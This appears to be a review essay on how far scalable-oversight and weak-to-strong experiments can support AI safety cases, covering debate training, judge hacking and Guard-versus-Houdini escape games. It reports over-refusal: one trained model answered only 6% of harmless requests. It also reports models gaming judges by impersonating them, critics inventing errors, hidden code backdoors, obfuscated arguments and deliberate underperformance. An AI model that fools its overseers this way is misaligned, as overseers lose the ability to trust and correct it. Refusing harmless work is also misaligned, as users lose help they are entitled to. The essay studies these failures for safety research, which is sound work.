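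Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used almost the same formula with a different ceiling. Agents developed methods for training small open models against ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect benchmark score each method closed. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a stated goal.

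A perfect score is a stricter ceiling, and it makes the figure easier to relate to safety. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining 18% counts as failure. Under an ordinary PGR, with an imperfect ceiling, some of that failure might not be counted. The figure combines several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so it falls to zero if a method brings no improvement on even one of them, however well it does on the others. It is still a relative measure, so a reviewer would need the starting scores to know how often the trained model misbehaved.

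The choice of ceiling mattered in a trial on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions over 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. A conventional PGR might use the released model as the ceiling, in which case the same result would be about 90%. Some of the 65% may also come from selection, because it was measured with the kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on.

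*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives a similar example for reward models. On unfamiliar preference data, its best weakly supervised method was 5.45 points behind a strong model trained on correct labels from that data, but only 0.23 points behind one trained on correct labels from the original training data.

The August study was more careful about the test set. Agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each behaviour completely hidden. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues still warn that each headline score is the best of roughly 150 and so "biased upwards". For some further tests they used the hidden benchmark to choose between the leading methods, which they say means it no longer counts as a test of that choice.

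### Tasks that have no ceiling to measure

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training for its April experiment partly because a computer can measure success as a single number. It notes that most alignment problems can't be measured this way. It hopes that better methods, developed on tasks with known answers, could then be used to train models to judge qualities that are harder to check, such as whether a research project is well designed.

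A developer cannot use a PGR to confirm that this has worked, because all three scores in the formula require correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues note that a developer who trains a model on easier tasks can therefore only predict how it will behave on harder ones. EleutherAI concludes from its uneven results that someone would have to check the outcome with a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

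Li and Cai prove that even a large amount of unlabelled data cannot, in general, establish whether a student is more accurate than the supervisor it learned from, although such data can reveal where the student and its supervisors disagree. They construct two situations with identical unlabelled data, supervisors' labels and students' predictions. A student that learns from one of the supervisors is more accurate than that supervisor in the first situation and less accurate in the second. Any procedure that uses no correct labels will therefore misjudge whether the student has improved on that supervisor at least half the time in one of the two situations.

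A modest number of correct labels is sometimes enough to settle the question. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small labelled sample from the target task to decide how far to trust their weak teacher. They set the threshold for keeping its labels so that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than 10% of those kept would be wrong, which left 16.1% of the data. Unlike a PGR, the 10% is an absolute limit on errors, but it applies to the training labels, not to the student's behaviour after training. The method also requires someone who can label a sample of the target task correctly.

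## Inferring from small models and test tasks to deployed systems

A PGR or a debate gain is measured on the models, judges and questions in one experiment. A developer who cites the result in a safety case has to argue for its external validity, because the safety case concerns a different system doing different work.

### What has to stay the same

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, set out formally what this argument requires. The largest models cost so much to train that researchers cannot train them repeatedly to try out changes. They experiment on cheaper stand-ins, or proxies, and assume that the findings carry over. König and colleagues define the effect of a change as

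τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe for training a model, *a* is a change to it, *y* is an outcome such as a test score, and ∅ means no change. The effect τ is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. König and colleagues have training recipes in mind, but the definition also fits an oversight experiment if ψ stands for the supervised system, *a* for using debate instead of consultancy, and *y* for the judge's accuracy.

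A small stand-in, ψ′, is externally valid if

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

To claim how much debate will help, a developer needs its effect to be the same in the small model and the large one, or a reliable rule for how the effect changes with size. The effect is the same if debate adds ten points to the judge's accuracy with the small model and also adds ten points with the large one. This has to hold across model families too, from one developer's models to another's. A developer who claims only that debate will help needs the effect to have the same sign in both systems.

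Such rules, called scaling laws, exist for some outcomes. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek's researchers, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But several groups have found that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Most of the successful predictions have also been about how well a model predicts text, which improves smoothly with size. Attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed results, and a gain in a judge's accuracy is more like a benchmark score than a measure of text prediction.

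Small models cannot show whether the equality holds, however many of them a researcher trains. König and colleagues conclude that researchers have to run further experiments at the larger scale. Small models also cannot be used to study a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. If a model is too weak to work out which objections its judge would miss, an experiment on it provides no evidence about how well debate would work against a model that can.

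### Four substitutions

Oversight experiments usually replace several parts of the real situation at once:

| Real situation | Laboratory stand-in | Can anyone test the substitution directly? |
|---|---|---|
| The model that the developer will deploy | A smaller or older model | Yes, once the larger model exists, on tasks with known answers |
| Work that nobody can check | Questions with an answer key | No, because nobody can score the real work |
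| Human judges | A weaker language model | Yes, by repeating the experiment with people |
| People supervising a superhuman model | A weak model supervising a stronger one | Only in part, until such a model exists |

Only the first row is purely a matter of external validity, as König and colleagues define it. The other rows change the method or the outcome itself, so the experiment may be measuring the wrong thing, which they call a threat to construct validity. One of their examples comes from research on whether models leak private data. To save money, researchers often train a finished model on the data several times, although in real training a model usually sees each text once. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so these experiments overestimate the leak. Other researchers estimate a model's benchmark score from a small sample of the questions, but those estimates fail for the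 best models, where an accurate score is most valuable.

Debate experiments suggest that model judges are a poor substitute for human judges, and that no simple correction would fix this, because the error can go in either direction. A developer with only the model judges' results would have overestimated debate's advantage over consultancy in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, and underestimated how much debate helped people in the study by Carro and colleagues.

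The second row is the hardest to deal with. A developer can wait for a larger model or recruit human judges, but scalable oversight is needed precisely because the real work has no answer key. The most a developer can do is show that the effect is stable across many kinds of checkable task, including some that closely resemble the real work, and then argue that the remaining difference is unimportant. The story experiments, where the answer was in a text hidden from the judge, fall far short of this standard.

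König and colleagues warn that these threats accumulate when a study combines several stand-ins, and weak-to-strong experiments typically combine all four. There is also little full-scale evidence to compare these experiments with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

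### Human errors and leaked answers

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments differ from the problem they want to solve, both of which could make the results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes imitation saliency as one difference between its experiments and humans supervising stronger models in the future. A strong model (the student) trained on a weak supervisor's labels can learn either to do the task or to predict the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. Today's models aren't pretrained to predict a smaller model's output, and the largest students in the experiments seemed to be worse at this than smaller ones. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for a model to copy than the weak supervisors' mistakes in the experiments.

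*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes an explanation for why students correct any errors at all. Training tends to find a simple pattern that fits the labels. If the strong model already has a clear concept of the task, "give the true answer" may be simpler than a rule that reproduces the teacher's odd mistakes. But if human raters consistently prefer answers that sound confident, "give the answer people would approve of" fits the labels better than the truth does. A model that has read a lot of human writing probably has a clear concept of what people find convincing, so this rule is also simple.

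If this is right, even the trend across model sizes could mislead. Larger students copy their weak teachers less in the laboratory, but they might copy human teachers more, because they are better at predicting people. A developer who extrapolated from the laboratory trend would then expect results to improve with model size when they would actually get worse. Nobody has shown that this happens, but experiments with weak models as teachers cannot rule it out. They also don't show what a student would learn from a supervisor with bad aims. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), which extends the method to tasks with many steps, notes that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to the strong one, but does not test this, for lack of suitable data.

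The other difference is pretraining leakage. The strong model's training text probably included many of the test questions, or others much like them. Simple science questions, for example, are common online. The weak labels then only have to bring out something the model has already read. A superhuman model's most important abilities may never appear in any text, since no person has them, and Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to bring out.

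Burns and colleagues ran a small test with images to see whether weak-to-strong generalization requires leaked answers. The student was a vision model that had learned from pictures without labels, so it had never seen an example of the classification task. The supervisor was AlexNet, a much older and weaker image classifier. The student still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so leaked answers are not necessary. They call the result a proof of concept, and it does not show how much leakage contributed to their results on language tasks.

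They also suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models, to see whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors. This would be a good test of imitation, because the children's mistakes would be human ones. It would not help with leakage, since the internet is full of explanations of things children that age do not know.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

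In the original experiments, the weak supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. People who supervise a new kind of work may not have this advantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compares them to a radiologist who is used to one type of scanner and misreads images from another.

To imitate this, they trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs that had been distorted in 19 different ways, such as with blur or noise. A strong model then learned from those labels. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the strong model was less accurate than its weak supervisor, although the same procedure on undistorted photographs had made it more accurate. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have found a real, repeatable improvement, but would have been wrong to expect it in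 most of the unfamiliar conditions.

Jeon and colleagues also found that weak supervisors differ much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, even when they differ only in the random starting point of their training. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first learns from the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weight of each supervisor as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without any information about which one that was. Jeon and colleagues report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best alternative methods on unfamiliar images, texts and preference data. In one preference test, supervisors trained to recognise helpful replies had to judge which replies were harmless, a shift that a safety team might well face.

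RAVEN depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they share a blind spot, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the student will learn that answer from the start. This seems like a serious limitation for human supervisors, who may share biases that nobody has noticed.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyse one kind of shift mathematically. They use the familiar example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a weak model may rely on the background. The share of atypical photographs, such as a cow in a desert, is η_ℓ in the data the supervisor learned from and η_u in the data it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor, given enough labels. If they differ, the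 student may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows.

The proof covers simple linear models, though experiments with real image classifiers followed the same pattern. It suggests that a developer cannot make up for a mismatch by collecting more weak labels. The developer also needs to know how the mix of cases in deployment compares with the mix supervisors have experience with, which few oversight studies report. Liu and colleagues improved results by retraining the student on only the examples it was most confident about. This does not require knowing which cases are atypical, but it repairs a known kind of mismatch and gives no assurance about others.

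### When the gap in ability grows

Most oversight experiments use one or two pairings of supervisor and system, so they cannot show how the result depends on the gap in capability between the two. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having many language models play four games, each with a "Guard" that tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" that tries to escape it.

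| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Guard | 9.4% |

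Every model played both roles against the others, apart from one that refused to take part in Wargames. From the results, Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of success when the ratings are equal and a one in eleven chance when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off when the model plays as well as possible. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the oversight games,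 they fitted lines to the results and used them to calculate the chance of success for any gap in general ability.

The rates in the table are for a gap of 400 points, and they fall further as the gap grows. They are also higher than the Guard would achieve in a single contest, because Engels and colleagues let a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

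Debate's success rate is misleadingly high compared with those of the other games. A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while a Guard that played at random in the other games would almost never win. At this gap, the fitted curve for debate therefore predicts almost no benefit from the judge's reasoning. A more hopeful finding is that more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, so a judge might keep up with more persuasive models. This held on three of the four question sets, while on the fourth, capability made little difference in either role.

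A fitted line can hide the cause of a trend, as it does in Backdoor Code. More capable models won more often as Houdini because they were more likely to write a working backdoor, not because their backdoors were harder to detect. Once nearly every model can write one that works, this advantage may stop growing, and a straight line would then overstate the danger. It would understate the danger if later models also became better at concealment.

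There are several reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, though they would have preferred to train them to do so. They ran only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for the chain by assuming that the steps are independent. In Wargames, a model that describes a clever escape may be unable to carry one out. The study also compares existing models from different companies, which differ in much more than general ability. König and colleagues point out that pooling model families this way gives an average effect, which may not hold for any particular family.

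The direction of the trend is better supported than the numbers, and the direction alone is reason not to assume that a result obtained with a small gap will hold with a large one. A developer who cites an oversight result should report the gap in the experiment, estimate the gap in deployment, and explain how success is expected to change between the two.

### Mitigations that worked on larger models

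Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents trained bad behaviour out of small models, provide more encouraging evidence. The researchers tested whether a method carries over by taking one that the agents had found on a small model and applying it to a larger one. These results are easy to confuse with those in which the agents searched afresh on a large model, which don't show whether a method carries over.

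The agents found the original methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied one method for each of the ten kinds of bad behaviour to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the withheld benchmark persisted. They had chosen these methods partly by their scores on that benchmark, so a separate audit is a less biased test. The audit used a tool called Petri, in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour over up to five turns of conversation, and a model then scores the worst response. The larger models generally behaved better after the training in these audits too.

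By contrast, the results for GLM-4-32B (32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion) come from new searches run on those models. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. The average audit score, where 1 is safest and 10 is worst, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B. The trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was also a new search. These results suggest that a developer could repeat the search on its own model, which may be more useful in practice than a method that transfers. But they do not show that a method found on a small model will work on a large one. When Wen and colleagues tried to transfer a weak-to-strong method to Claude Sonnet 4, they detected no gain.

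The withheld benchmarks also differed in how far they departed from the tasks the agents worked with. For power seeking, the agents worked with some text-based games from a benchmark, and the researchers withheld other games from the same benchmark. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, the withheld test moved to a setting where the model uses tools. Success on the prompt injection test is stronger evidence of transfer because the model faced a new kind of situation.

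The breadth of the original tests seems to have mattered. When agents tried to improve resistance to jailbreaks using only one benchmark, their best methods did not carry over to other benchmarks. One such model answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, so it had become safer largely by refusing nearly everything. A higher score also did not always mean a better audit result. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the audit score from 7.5 to 5.4, while the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7, a difference well within the noise. Chen and colleagues checked this for only two kinds of behaviour and do not draw a firm conclusion.

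For a safety case, this evidence covers part of the gap in model size and little else. A factor of 4.7 is small compared with the thousandfold difference in computing power across which DeepSeek's researchers made their prediction. With only one larger model per behaviour, nobody can estimate how the effect changes with size. Benchmarks and automated audits supplied the scores, so no weak supervisor had to judge work it could not check. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would normally undergo before release.

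### How nuclear regulators use small-scale tests

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because they cannot break a main cooling pipe in a working power station to see whether the emergency cooling works. Instead, they simulate the accident on a computer and check the simulation against experiments, many of them in smaller facilities. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to accept realistic simulations in licensing if the operator quantified their uncertainty. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes a 14-step method for quantifying it, called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty. Analysts first specify the accident and the plant, rank the physical processes by their importance to safety, and freeze the version of the simulation so that later changes cannot affect the conclusions. After using the simulation's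 documentation to check that it covers the important processes, they compare it with tests of single processes, at up to full size where possible, and with tests of whole systems. They measure how the errors change with scale, separating consistent bias from random variation. Finally, they add the uncertainty about the state of the reactor, calculate how much each source of error affects the result, and combine them all into an estimate with a 95% probability level. They can compare this estimate with a legal limit, such as the 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) that the metal casing of the fuel must not exceed.

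Oversight researchers could copy several of these steps now. They could freeze the protocol, the judge's instructions and the model versions before the final tests, and repeat the tests after any change. This would be demanding for a system like the one in UK AISI's debate sketch, which the developer keeps retraining during deployment. They could also rank the conditions a result depends on, such as the gap in ability, how familiar the supervisors are with the material, and whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors.

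Testing single processes separately from whole systems would suit debate well. Researchers could test how accurately a company's own staff judge small claims from real research, using the best available model, even if they could only test complete debates on simpler questions with known answers. They could also run the same protocol across several model sizes and ability gaps, and report the trend with its uncertainty. Engels and colleagues have started doing this, but with games far simpler than real oversight.

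The NRC also allows a demonstrably conservative analysis when an operator cannot give a realistic estimate with its uncertainty. A developer might similarly test oversight under harsher conditions than those in deployment, for instance with a larger gap in ability between the overseer and the model, or with a model trained to deceive. Showing that the conditions really are harsher is difficult, because a weak model trained to deceive may still be easier to supervise than a stronger model that deceives only occasionally.

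Oversight research cannot yet copy the simulation step. A reactor simulation uses physical equations for heat and flow, which give engineers reason to expect that results at one size are informative about another. Engineers then use experiments to determine how far to trust the simulation. Oversight researchers have no comparable theory of how a judge's accuracy depends on the abilities of the judge and the model, and the lines that Engels and colleagues fitted describe past results without explaining them. Unlike a reactor, a capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently in deployment. A trend measured across smaller models would not reveal this if those models could not do the same.

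## Whether the gains survive optimisation against the overseer

Most of the debate gains described so far come from models that researchers only instructed to argue. A developer who relied on debate would also train the model on the judge's verdicts, which would make whatever persuades the judge more common, including some false claims. This training could lead to judge hacking, where the model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Judge hacking could eliminate a gain that was real before training.

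### Prompted models and trained models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a training method, in which AI agents learn by playing a zero-sum game against copies of themselves and a person decides which side gave the most true and useful information. Most later experiments left out the training. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, say they tested only whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal of which answers are correct, which they describe as a narrow prerequisite for the debate safety case.

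An experiment with a prompted model measures how well a judge evaluates the arguments the model happens to produce, but a safety case concerns a model that has had many chances during training to learn which arguments that judge rewards. The safety case also has to allow for the possibility that a capable model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which would make even results from trained models misleading.

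*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an early experiment with trained debaters, again used stories hidden from the judge. The researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, and half the time it was wrong. This design can show whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve, but not whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the model never chooses an answer.

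### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

The debate training study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which recovered 45% of the gap, was mainly a test of judge hacking. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The larger model started out slightly worse than the judge at these problems but soon overtook it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that set the ceiling.

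They compared three arrangements:

- **Baseline:** the model writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The share of favourable votes is the model's reward.
- **Debate:** a second copy of the model criticises the solution before the judge votes. If the solver's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. Training improves both roles in the same model.
- **Debate with a rebuttal:** the solver also replies to the critique before the vote.

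To measure the judge's quality, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, respectively, and FP and TN are the same for incorrect solutions. Suppose that 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the incorrect ones. Its MCC is 0.69. If the solver then learns tricks that make the judge accept 69 correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones, the MCC falls to 0.20. The solver's reward goes up because the judge accepts 96 solutions instead of 69, even though the solutions are no better.

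In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the solver's accuracy declined from its peak. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

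With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and in the baseline the rising reward would suggest that training was still going well.

Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy without preventing hacking. These failures make it more likely that the critic caused the improvement. However, debate training was slower. The researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. This slower pace may explain some of the delay in judge hacking.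 The comparison also rests on only three baseline runs and four debate runs.

Another experiment suggests why models learn these exploits so readily. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model's gains in mathematics generalised much less well to new problems, but its gains in persuading the judge shrank only slightly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn habits from a few tasks on which the judge is exploitable and use them everywhere.

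### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. The successful runs penalised critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way. But a length limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words. It also blocks only the exploit that the researchers had noticed. A critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to notice, but a developer with no answer key might miss a less obvious problem.

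Training also made the critic less honest. In one version, it was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. By late in training it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to attack every solution. This is a good reason not to apply results from prompted debates to trained models. Elasky and colleagues obtained their gains with a critic that was free to agree with the solution, whereas this reward trains a critic not to agree.

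To test a judge that was further behind, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge then held up worst in the baseline, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved with a critique alone. This is encouraging, because an extra round of argument partly made up for a weaker judge. The arguments themselves were less encouraging, because the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem when the solver could not reply. When there was a rebuttal, the solver used it to make accusations and wrote in capital letters.

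The judge may limit the method more than the critic does. The researchers trained a critic on the correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict. Debate depends on true criticism being persuasive, and that was hard to achieve here even with a model that could learn to recognise the truth.

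### Accurate solutions from a failing judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with mathematics problems and a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critics learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems came from an easier set, and that the model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning.

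The easier problems may help explain the critics' behaviour. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to report, so it can raise its reward only by making sound work look faulty. But DeepMind's critics had plenty of real mistakes to find, and they also overwhelmed the judge until the researchers limited the length of their critiques. The two studies differed in their models and limits as well as their problems, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

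Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge becomes so strict that it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. A correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average, so training continues to favour correct answers. This might satisfy a developer who planned to deploy the solver without a critic. But the debate safety case also uses debates during deployment to check each finished research paper, and this judge would reject four out of five good papers. A developer therefore has to report the accuracy of the solutions and of the judge separately, and say which the safety case depends on.

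### Instructions to mislead

To test whether debate training also works on a model that starts with bad intentions, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with ordinary instructions. This happened both with debate and in the baseline, but debate still had the higher peak and protected the judge better.

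The result with a critic was less reassuring. When the researchers told both sides to mislead the weakened judge, the critic made up arithmetic errors, and training did not stop this. The judge became less accurate, but the solver's accuracy still improved almost as much as before.

Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test. The solver dropped them because solving the problem was the easier way to earn reward. A model that had acquired its own aim might not give it up so easily, and could resist training through exploration hacking. The experiment shows that rewards can override a prompt, which is a much weaker result than showing that they can remove a hidden goal.

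### Choosing the best of many arguments

To optimise against a judge without the expense of training runs, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment had a model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge, a weaker model, scored every pair. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring solution out of ten or twenty. This imitates training because it moves the output towards what the judge scores highly, though the model does not change. They could also select the most damaging critiques, which allowed them to optimise the solver and the critic separately.

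On programming problems, the solutions the judge rated highest were less accurate than average, so even this light optimisation pressure led to judge hacking. Adding a critic removed the effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
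|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard mathematics, with room for improvement | Easier mathematics, mostly solved from the start | Programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Pressure on the judge | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from up to 20 samples |
| Solutions | Slightly higher peak, which lasted | Became more accurate | Generally more accurate with a critic |
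| Judge hacking | Much slower with short critiques | Critics exploited the judge | Less with a critic |

The finding about stronger critiques seems to conflict with preliminary runs at DeepMind, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the two together is essential. If Arcadia's result also held for full training, a developer could use a fixed critic and avoid the dishonest habits that critics pick up in training.

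The result may not hold under training, because selection is a much weaker process. Choosing among twenty solutions to one question cannot teach a model a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Over a long training run, a solver might also learn to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its selection may have been too weak for the critic's improvement to matter. The main results cover only 28 questions, partly because generating the arguments cost about $500 per question. With so few questions, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

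### Flaws that neither side can find

Both experiments with trained critics involved fairly short arguments. In longer ones, a dishonest debater can also win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in debates between people on physics questions. Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, such as being evasive or using ambiguous terms, the researchers changed the rules, but they could not find a rule that stopped obfuscation.

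Their simplest illustration involves a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater nevertheless claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into eight ranges, and asserts that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these eight assertions is false. The opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, which neither side can do, so it has to guess which range to challenge. If the dishonest debater splits that range into eight, and then does so once more, the whole argument has 512 small ranges. A judge who checks one at random will find the dishonest debater right 511 times out of 512.

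An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge, because it may also have hundreds of steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. If judges trust such arguments, they will accept false conclusions, and if they distrust them, they will reject true ones.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent (the estimator) only has to say how likely each range is to contain the factor, rather than find the flaw. It can answer "one in eight" for all of them. The prover then picks a range and bets that this probability is too high or too low. If the prover bets "too high" without knowing where the factor is, it gains 1/8 in seven cases out of eight and loses 7/8 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can achieve roughly this result in general, using not much more computing power than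 the prover.

The protocol needs stable arguments because an honest prover has to win by the same small margins. If the number really is prime and the prover can show this for every range, it can bet "too high" each time and win. But a conclusion that fails if any one of eight claims fails has a stability number, ρ, of 8. With three levels of such claims, the theorem guarantees the honest prover an average reward of only 1/8⁴, or 1/4,096, where the largest reward in a round is 1. That might be too weak a signal for training. The protocol is better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, than to long chains in which every step is essential.

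The protocol therefore makes obfuscated arguments less dangerous but doesn't distinguish true ones from false ones. Barnes and Christiano had posed the problem of distinguishing them, and they believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check. Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and the proof, adds in an online discussion that both debaters must know roughly the same things, as copies of one model do. A stronger prover could make arguments that a weaker estimator can't defend against, so a developer who used an older, more trusted model as the estimator could not rely on the proof.

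No one knows how often trained models would obfuscate. Irving says oversight experiments since the original proposal have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. In the story debates, a quotation often settled the question, and a 150-word critique of a mathematics solution leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden flaw. The lack of obfuscation in published results is therefore poor evidence that debate training would avoid it.

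### Mistakes that judges have in common

Systematic mistakes by human judges could make debate fail even if training worked perfectly because, as Irving points out, they could spoil the exhaustive examination that debate is supposed to match. Irving's example is using AI for safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can exploit people's cognitive biases. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's arguments to add logical fallacies, add unnecessary jargon, increase their length, or exploit people's attachment to the first thing they hear. These changes moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards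 the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself.

It is hard to tell from this result how large the effect would be with trained debaters. The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or mock the jargon. The effect might be weaker in a real debate. But a model wrote these manipulations from instructions, and training against a judge could produce more effective ones.

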